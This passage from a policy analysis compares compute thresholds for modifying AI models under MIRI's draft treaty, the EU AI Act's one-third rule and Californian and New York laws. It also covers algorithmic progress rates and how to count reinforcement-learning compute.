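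The treaty would count none of this gain, because both harnesses ran the same parameters. But much of the 37-point difference is probably ability that training had already produced and that the Standard harness kept the models from using. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness took that reasoning away.

Other harnesses do add something new. A third one, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with the scores of human players, who had no such tools.

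### Merging models

Developers can also combine existing models, usually by averaging their parameters. This works best when the models are fine-tuned copies of the same base model, because each parameter then has a similar function in every copy.

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged image-recognition models that they had fine-tuned with different settings. The merged model scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a standard test, which was a record at the time and higher than any of the models they had merged. Scores on that test had little room to rise, and a result for images doesn't show how much a language model would gain.

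Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models takes one addition and one multiplication per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, which is as much as a model of that size uses to process a single token. Averaging could never come near a threshold, so it hardly matters whether the treaty counts it as "optimising" parameters.

The training that went into the copies matters more. Suppose ten developers each train a copy of the same open-weight model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the limit, and someone averages the weights of the ten copies. The merged model draws on 9 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, nine times what any one developer could legally use. It would probably be weaker than a model trained with the whole amount in one run. A rule that covered only the last step, the averaging, would count almost none of that compute.

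### How better methods erode a fixed limit

A fixed limit also allows more capable models each year as researchers improve training methods and data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years, training with 10^23 FLOP will achieve what takes r^t × 10^23 FLOP today.

The threefold yearly fall that MIRI cites comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers only pre-training, from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and found a rate of about sixfold. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one capability scale, then assumed that:

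capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, which averages 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, since these share methods and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

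The weak point is k, which was estimated from only twelve models in three families, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold yearly fall, and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies a twentyfold fall. A lower k implies a larger fall because extra compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The full range for the yearly fall is from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50.

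MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, gives a higher range of 16 to 60 times per year. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute others need to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each of several benchmark scores, he took the models that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median of these lines gave a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gave almost 60. The table shows what each estimate would mean for the limit if the rate lasted three years.

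| Estimate | Yearly factor | What 10^23 FLOP would then match, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The amount in the first row is almost the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and the amount in the second is more than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP after three years at the threefold rate, or to 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP at the sixfold rate. The lower limit would give a developer just enough compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens.

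The approval threshold would also weaken. After three years at the sixfold rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, would match a run of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP today, more than twice what the treaty allows for any new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute to detect training that reaches the same capability. A separate ban in MIRI's draft on research into better algorithms is meant to prevent this, but it wouldn't undo progress made before the treaty took effect.

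The last two rows of the table are the least reliable. Scher's own overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the data includes each reasoning model's score at its highest setting but not the computation spent on reasoning. Some of the apparent progress in training therefore comes from extra computation at the time of use, which is a separate way around the limit. A critic in the comments added that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would also inflate the rate.

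Still, one of the post's examples makes slow progress hard to believe. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It also used many more tokens per answer, so the saving in training came partly from having users generate longer answers.

All these rates describe whole models, and mostly their pre-training, so applying them to a limit on post-training is only an illustration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training but did not explain how it reached that figure. The post offers a guess that the compute required for all training combined falls about tenfold a year,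 with a likely range of 2 to 50, and says that this guess might change from day to day.

Post-training methods have improved, for example through the higher-precision calculations that helped Khatri and colleagues, but one improvement doesn't establish how fast they improve each year.

The size of a training run may also affect how much it gains from better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with more compute. Most of the other changes they tested helped by less than a factor of two each, whatever the size of the run. They concluded that large developers had benefited much more from algorithmic progress than small ones.

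Epoch AI calculates that these results imply a yearly factor of 2.23 for training runs of 10^23 FLOP. After three years at that rate, the treaty's limit would allow what takes 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is well under half the figure in the first row of the table. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also tested only models trained from scratch. Someone who adds 10^23 FLOP to a model that took 10^25 to pre-train might get the gains of the larger scale, the smaller scale or something in between.

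### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure for improvements made after pre-training. They called it the compute-equivalent gain, and defined it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the new performance.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach the new performance without the improvement.
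4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on these tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The table gives some of the estimates, and a 1 in the last column means that running the model takes no more compute than before.

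| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 |
| Toolformer | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS, a harness that searches through possible actions | Over 10 | None | 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | 1 |

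Most of the gains in the paper were above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a third of MIRI's limit.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn against trusting any single estimate, because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. An estimate can also be high because more pre-training barely helps on that test, rather than because the improvement is very useful. On one maths benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave fine-tuning plus majority voting a gain of 1.2 million, a figure too high to take literally.

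They also suspected that several improvements together would add less than the individual figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues later found this for changes to pre-training, where multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain but the combined changes achieved only 7.9-fold. The main new estimate for post-training comes from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Berg, cited by Epoch AI, which found that early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient on science and maths tests.

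There is good evidence that many of these gains depend on the base model. If so, a treaty that stopped people from training stronger models would also restrict what others could add. Step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools. Keeping the model's reasoning and adding compaction brought Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, though on a different set of games. Some techniques also seem to give only a one-time gain. Once a developer takes a majority vote, for instance, there may not be a much better way to choose among the same answers. But nobody has established how much further a given model can be improved, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using today's strongest published models.

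Another reply is that methods such as LATS make every answer expensive. A company that serves millions of customers can't easily afford 80 or 200 times as much computation per answer. Someone who needs only a few successes might not care. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that what matters for catastrophic risk is whether a model can do a task at all. A commenter objected that today's models are far from doing anything catastrophic that cheaply, and that cost matters for the hardest work they can do now. The reply about cost also doesn't apply to every method, since Toolformer made the model no more expensive to run and Astra's better harness made it cheaper.

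## Laws that already count compute spent on modification

Some lawmakers and regulators already count the compute used to modify a model, but they do so to decide who has legal duties, not to forbid the modification. The European Union compares the added compute with the compute used to train the original model. California and New York add the two together. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have set a fixed threshold for the added compute, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

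### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The Act accepts that someone can turn a model into a new one by fine-tuning it, but doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider. The European Commission filled this gap in its guidelines of July 2025. It treats a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes the model, as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test for this is:

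compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission first considered a fixed threshold, which its consultation draft set at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. DeepSeek's distillation run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 3.6 to 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, would have exceeded that threshold. Under the final rule, the threshold for a model like Apertus 70B is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 750 times higher than in the draft.

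A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute is supposed to estimate it. If that isn't possible either, the Commission replaces the relative line with one of two fixed ones:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original model has systemic risk;
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) if it doesn't.

These fallbacks can be much stricter than the rule they replace. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold drops from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of MIRI's cap. A run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's might exceed the lower threshold. Modifiers of open-weight models can usually avoid the fallback, because developers tend to publish parameter and training-token counts.

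When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's online interface, it can be unclear who the modifier is, because the customer never holds the resulting parameters. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the parameters may be an important factor.

### What a new provider has to do

The Commission asks a modifier who crosses the compute threshold for technical documentation of the modification only, not of the whole model. The modifier also needs a copyright policy for the data used in the modification and has to publish a summary of that data. A modifier from outside the EU has to appoint a representative there too. Someone who publishes the modified model under a free and open-source licence doesn't need the documentation or the representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

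The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training starts, including after release, as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version made this explicit. If a company doubles its own model's training compute with reinforcement learning, as xAI claims to have done for Grok 4, it hasn't created a new model. An outsider who did the same would use three times the compute at which the Commission presumes that the outsider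 has become a new provider.

The difference is reasonable because the original provider already has the duties and has to keep its documentation up to date. It also has to keep counting the model's training compute and notify the Commission if later training takes the total past 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines are not binding on providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these parts of the Act and has said it will follow the guidelines when it does, so a company that disregards them is relying on winning in court.

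### The rule on weak and strong base models

The table applies the one-third rule to four of the base models that the earlier comparison with MIRI's limit used.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line for a modification (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | about 130 |
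| A model on the scale of the largest runs in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | about 1,700 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would ban training a new model. For the largest model, an outside company could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, without taking on a provider's duties. The stronger the base model, the larger the change a company can make without taking on those duties. Few outsiders could make such a change today, because the companies that own the strongest models mostly keep the parameters private.

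The Commission uses a relative threshold because it wants to know whether the original provider's documentation and safety tests still describe the model. Such a threshold would be a strange way to restrict dangerous capabilities. Training on another trillion tokens could make a small model's documentation badly out of date, but is a modest addition for a model trained on 30 trillion. The Commission also argues that training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore catch a change to a large model but miss the same change to a small one.

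That argument supports a line that rises with the number of parameters, but the Commission's line also rises with the amount of data used to train the original model. Of the Commission's two small example models, the one with 600 million parameters was trained on much more data than the one with 2.6 billion, so their lines are similar, at 4.3 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A modifier could train the smaller model on 12 trillion tokens before reaching its line, but the larger one on only about 3 trillion.

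The Commission also assumes that a modification of this size will have used a lot of data, which is why it asks for a copyright policy and a data summary. That assumption holds for continued pre-training but not necessarily for reinforcement learning, where the model generates most of the text it learns from. R1-Zero, for example, was trained on about 330,000 questions at most. A modifier could exceed the threshold with reinforcement learning and have very little outside data to summarise.

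### Changes that the rule misses

A model can change a great deal with far less than a third of its original compute. DeepSeek-R1 scored about twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on the 2024 AIME, after post-training that probably took a few per cent of V3's pre-training compute at most. An outside company that made the same improvement would have stayed well below the EU's one-third threshold.

The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification was significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, points out that regulators will assess the degree of change case by case. This gives the Commission flexibility but makes it hard for a company to predict whether it will count as a provider. Compute will probably still decide nearly every case, because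 the Commission's published answers to common questions sound firmer. They say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most of those who fine-tune will fall below this high threshold.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a law journal article from December 2025, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They would apply the same test to product liability, so a company that substantially modified a model would become its "manufacturer" and could be liable for defects. The choice of threshold would then matter much more than it does for a documentation duty. They also propose a public database of models and modifications, which could make the one-third rule easier to apply if it recorded how much compute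 each step used.

Such a record would help with chains of modifications, which the guidelines don't address. Suppose three companies in a row each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive. The final model has taken 2.2 times the original compute, so more than half of its training compute was spent after the original provider finished. But if each company compares the compute it added with that of the model it started from, none of them becomes a provider.

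A similar gap exists just below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Someone who adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 has used 31% as much compute as the original training, so the test doesn't make them a provider. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. On a plain reading of the guidelines, nobody has to notify the Commission, because the original provider's model is still below the threshold and the modifier isn't a provider.

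The Act's separate rule for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, doesn't depend on compute. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without training anything, because it has changed what the system is for.

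### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, demand corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

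The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The AI Office hasn't named the recipients. Mätzler, who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects them to have checked which rules apply to them.

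Neither account mentions the one-third rule, and there seems to be no public case of the Commission applying it to a modifier. The apparent lack of cases is consistent with CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of newer official answers, which reports that the AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fail. The summary also discusses how duties shift when another company modifies a model, mentioning the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system.

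The rule seems not to have changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025, and Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models.

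### Composer 2

When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to exceed a third of the original model's compute. In March 2026, Cursor, the coding-software company behind Composer 1.5, released one that far exceeded that threshold. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention a base model, but a developer found an identifier in the software's responses that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed this, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, and a co-founder acknowledged that the post should have credited Kimi. Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

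Cursor trained the model in two phases. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes continued pre-training on data that was mainly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Particle.news reports that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, put the Kimi base at roughly a quarter of the final model's training compute and Cursor's own training at the rest. The added compute was therefore about three times the original:

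0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

This is nine times the EU's line. The figure is Cursor's own and may include work that the Commission wouldn't count, such as generating rollouts. But Cursor would have to have overstated the added compute ninefold for the true figure to fall below the line. Leaving out generation would reduce it by much less, since training accounts for six-tenths of the operations in each cycle by the simple count for DeepSeek's method.

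Cursor went further with its next model, Composer 2.5, in May 2026. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that the model started from the same version of Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute. Cursor's training would then have used 5.7 times the compute of the base model, or 17 times the EU's threshold.

A rough estimate in FLOP lets us compare Composer 2 with the other thresholds. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a recent model, that training took 2.9 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor would then have added 9 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, around a hundred times MIRI's cap, bringing the total to 1.2 to 2.3 × 10^25.

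That total is above the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission counts the compute used to train inherited parameters towards it. Cursor might therefore have the heavier duties for models with systemic risk, even though Moonshot's base model would have been below the threshold. Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is exempt because it is a specialised coding tool. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, but it counts code as text, and a model that plans and carries out whole software projects is hard to compare with a speech transcriber, the Commission's example of a narrow model.

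No regulator seems to have responded publicly to Cursor's disclosure. The AI Office hasn't said who received its requests, so Cursor may have been among them. The rule also depends heavily on companies disclosing their base models. Without the identifier, outsiders would not have known that there was an original model whose compute they should compare with Cursor's.

### Adding later training to the total

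California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the act covers the model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

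Reinforcement learning can now take as much compute as pre-training, so counting both suits current practice better than Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training. Counting both also means developers gain nothing by relabelling one as the other.

Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

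SB 53 is less clear about people who modify someone else's model. The total includes the original training run, but the act defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. Read strictly, the act wouldn't cover a company that added 10^24 FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26, because the company has used only a hundredth of the threshold. A looser reading would make every hobbyist who fine-tuned that model a frontier developer, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

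New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the same threshold of 10^26 operations, provided the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed a gap that MIRI's draft leaves open. Amendments in 2026 brought the act's definitions close to those of SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test, so later training should count towards the total in New York too. Developers there will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

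Composer 2 would fall outside both laws. Even the higher estimate of its total compute is less than a quarter of 10^26 FLOP.

### The fixed line in SB 1047

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A base model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

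Someone who met both conditions would have become the developer of a new covered model, with their own duties to test it, be able to shut it down and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Otherwise, the modified model would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duty of care would have extended to it. Like the EU's rule, the threshold determined which of two companies was responsible, but SB 1047 left more responsibility with the original developer when the change was small.

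The cost condition would have made little difference at recent prices. At Heim and Koessler's rate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $21 million. The condition would have exempted people only after the price of compute fell by more than half.

For a base model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, SB 1047's threshold would have been 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's 33%. For a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have been 6%, while the EU's stays at 33%.

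Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that rules aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly to the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably took less than a five-hundredth of that amount.

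### Three designs compared

The table shows how much compute someone would have to add to trigger each rule. The figures for the cumulative laws apply to developers modifying their own models.

| Design | Rule | Base of 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Base of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | MIRI's draft treaty | 10^23 | 10^23 | Prohibition |
| Absolute | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Doesn't apply, because the base is too small | 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million | Fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties |
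| Relative | EU guidelines | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| Cumulative | SB 53, and RAISE as amended | 9.7 × 10^25 | Nothing, as the base is already over | Transparency and incident reports |

The cumulative design is strictest for strong models and most lenient for weak ones, while the relative design allows the strongest models the largest changes. Only MIRI's draft sets the same limit for strong and weak models, because it is meant to limit what anyone adds to an existing model.

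The three laws and the EU guidelines use compute to trigger duties, whereas the treaty draft prohibits training above its limit. Cursor could add three times Kimi K2.5's compute and still sell Composer 2 in Europe if it did the paperwork and any required safety evaluations. Regulators have stronger powers, but these depend on risk. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under MIRI's treaty draft, Cursor would have had to stop after about 1% of the training it added, whatever the model could do.

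## How to count the compute used after initial training

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the same reinforcement-learning run could be legal or illegal depending on which operations count towards the limit of 10^23 FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and that the thresholds need more precise definitions.

### Two estimates and their errors

A developer can estimate training compute from the hardware, using chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation, or from the model, using parameters and tokens.

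Utilisation is the hardest term to determine in the hardware estimate. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for training language models, so someone who knows only the chips and the hours could be wrong by up to a factor of three. The estimate also covers everything the chips did, including work that the rules may exclude, and current tools can't measure the utilisation of each process when two share a chip. But because it covers all of that work, the estimate gives a useful ceiling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, similarly notes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound for any single job.

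An estimate based on the model can separate the stages of training, because each stage has its own token count. But it omits any stage the developer doesn't report, and the simple formula leaves out the compute used for attention, which matters when a model writes long answers.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates, one from counting the model's operations and one from hardware use, and to use their geometric mean. If the operation count is 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP and the hardware estimate is 1.4 × 10^23, a difference that matches the average gap they found, the result is 1.18 × 10^23. If a regulator wants only one estimate, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware one, because it works for any training method and reveals less about the model. For its own database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, since hardware estimates typically require more assumptions.

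The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept any method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents the assumptions. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, would allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%. An error of 30% is tolerable in a rule that triggers paperwork. But under a ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP, a developer who reported 8 × 10^22 might have used 1.04 × 10^23 and broken the law. To be sure of complying, the developer would have to keep the estimate below about 7.7 × 10^22.

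### Why reinforcement learning is harder to measure

Reinforcement learning makes utilisation much less predictable, because chips sit idle until the longest answers are finished. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a training system, reports that adding chips doesn't help much, because the speed of writing an answer depends on how fast a chip can read its memory.

Developers increasingly avoid the delay by generating and training at the same time. *Miles v0.1* (2026), another training system, won't start such a run unless generation and training use separate pools of chips. This makes counting easier, because the developer can record chip-hours and utilisation for each pool. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) instead describes generation and training taking turns on the same chips, with training interrupting generation whenever enough samples have accumulated. The total chip-hours then don't show how much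 went to each task.

Some systems also mix different types of chip. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) assigns each stage of reinforcement learning to the chips that suit it best. The Commission tells developers with mixed hardware to use an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and an average utilisation. This can give a very inaccurate total if the types do different jobs. Suppose 100 fast chips (10^15 FLOP/s) train at 30% utilisation while 300 slower ones (3 × 10^14 FLOP/s) generate at 10%. Together they perform 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but using the averages gives only 2.9 × 10^16, which is 27% too low. Calculating each group's compute separately and adding the results avoids the error.

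Scoring adds a third workload. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation, scoring and the model's interaction with outside software. The system also runs redundant rollouts so that slow ones don't hold up training, which means the chips may generate text that the model never trains on.

### One run, several totals

Suppose a developer trains a dense 70-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The model generates 20 million rollouts of 16,000 tokens each, and the developer trains on half of them:

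- updates: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10^7 × 16,000) ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP;
- generation: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^7 × 16,000) ≈ 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The updates alone are below MIRI's limit, but updates and generation together exceed it, at 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP. The table adds one item at a time. Its last two rows apply only if the developer also runs a reference copy of the model on the rollouts used in training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and scores all the rollouts with another 70-billion-parameter model.

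| Operations included | Running total (FLOP) | Against 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 6.7 × 10^22 | Below |
| + generating the rollouts used in training | 9.0 × 10^22 | Below |
| + generating the discarded rollouts | 1.12 × 10^23 | Above |
| + running the reference copy | 1.34 × 10^23 | Above |
| + running the scoring model | 1.79 × 10^23 | Above |

So the discarded rollouts decide whether the basic version of this run is legal.

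The run's compute would be harder to estimate from chip-hours alone. If the updates ran at 30% utilisation and the generation at 10%, the run would take about 189,000 H100-hours. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would give an estimate of 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the limit, while assuming 10% would give 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, well below it.

### What different rules include

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage, counts the compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission applies this broad count to models with systemic risk, and to any model when assessing whether it has systemic risk. Otherwise, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same training run can have two official totals.

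In a study the EU commissioned, Erben and colleagues count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead counts everything the developer spends on the whole project, except for resources that were already open and work done only to reduce risks to society.

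The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run but does not otherwise list what to include, so its column in the table is partly interpretation.

| Does the total include… | EU, broad count | MIRI draft | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts used in training? | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded rollouts? | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Running a scoring model? | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
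| Training a scoring model? | No | No, it has its own limit | Yes | Only if both models train together |
| Synthetic data from another model? | Yes, unless public | No | Yes, unless already open | No, if others could reuse it |
| Training the teacher in distillation? | No | No, it has its own limit | Yes, unless already open | No |
| Failed runs? | No | No, each has its own limit | Yes | No |
| Hyperparameter searches? | Unclear if automated | Yes, if large | Yes | No |

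**Rollouts.** The Commission's annex on compute doesn't name rollouts, but they fit its rule on private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. MIRI's definition of a training run, by Scher and colleagues, includes self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself. Self-play is mostly generation, so they probably meant to count the compute used for generation. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and updating the model on it took about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

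Erben and colleagues nevertheless exclude outputs that never enter a parameter update. Their rule would leave the basic example at 9.0 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit. It would also let a developer generate ten times as many rollouts and keep only the most useful ones without increasing the counted total.

Rollouts can also be hard to tell from ordinary synthetic data. When generation and training happen at the same time, the model trains on rollouts from slightly older versions of itself. *ReFlow* (2026) explains that training becomes unstable if these versions are too old, but there is no exact age at which a rollout stops being part of the run. A developer could generate a large batch one day, train on it the next, and call the first day's work inference. A rule that counted the compute used to generate all training data written by the model or its earlier versions would prevent this.

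**Scoring models.** A program that checks maths answers uses little compute, but a large scoring model can use as much as generation does, as the table of totals shows. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, criticises existing rules for ignoring this compute, because the quality of the scores determines what reinforcement learning can teach. It notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could use 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune an existing model into a better scorer, then another 10^23 to train the main model with it.

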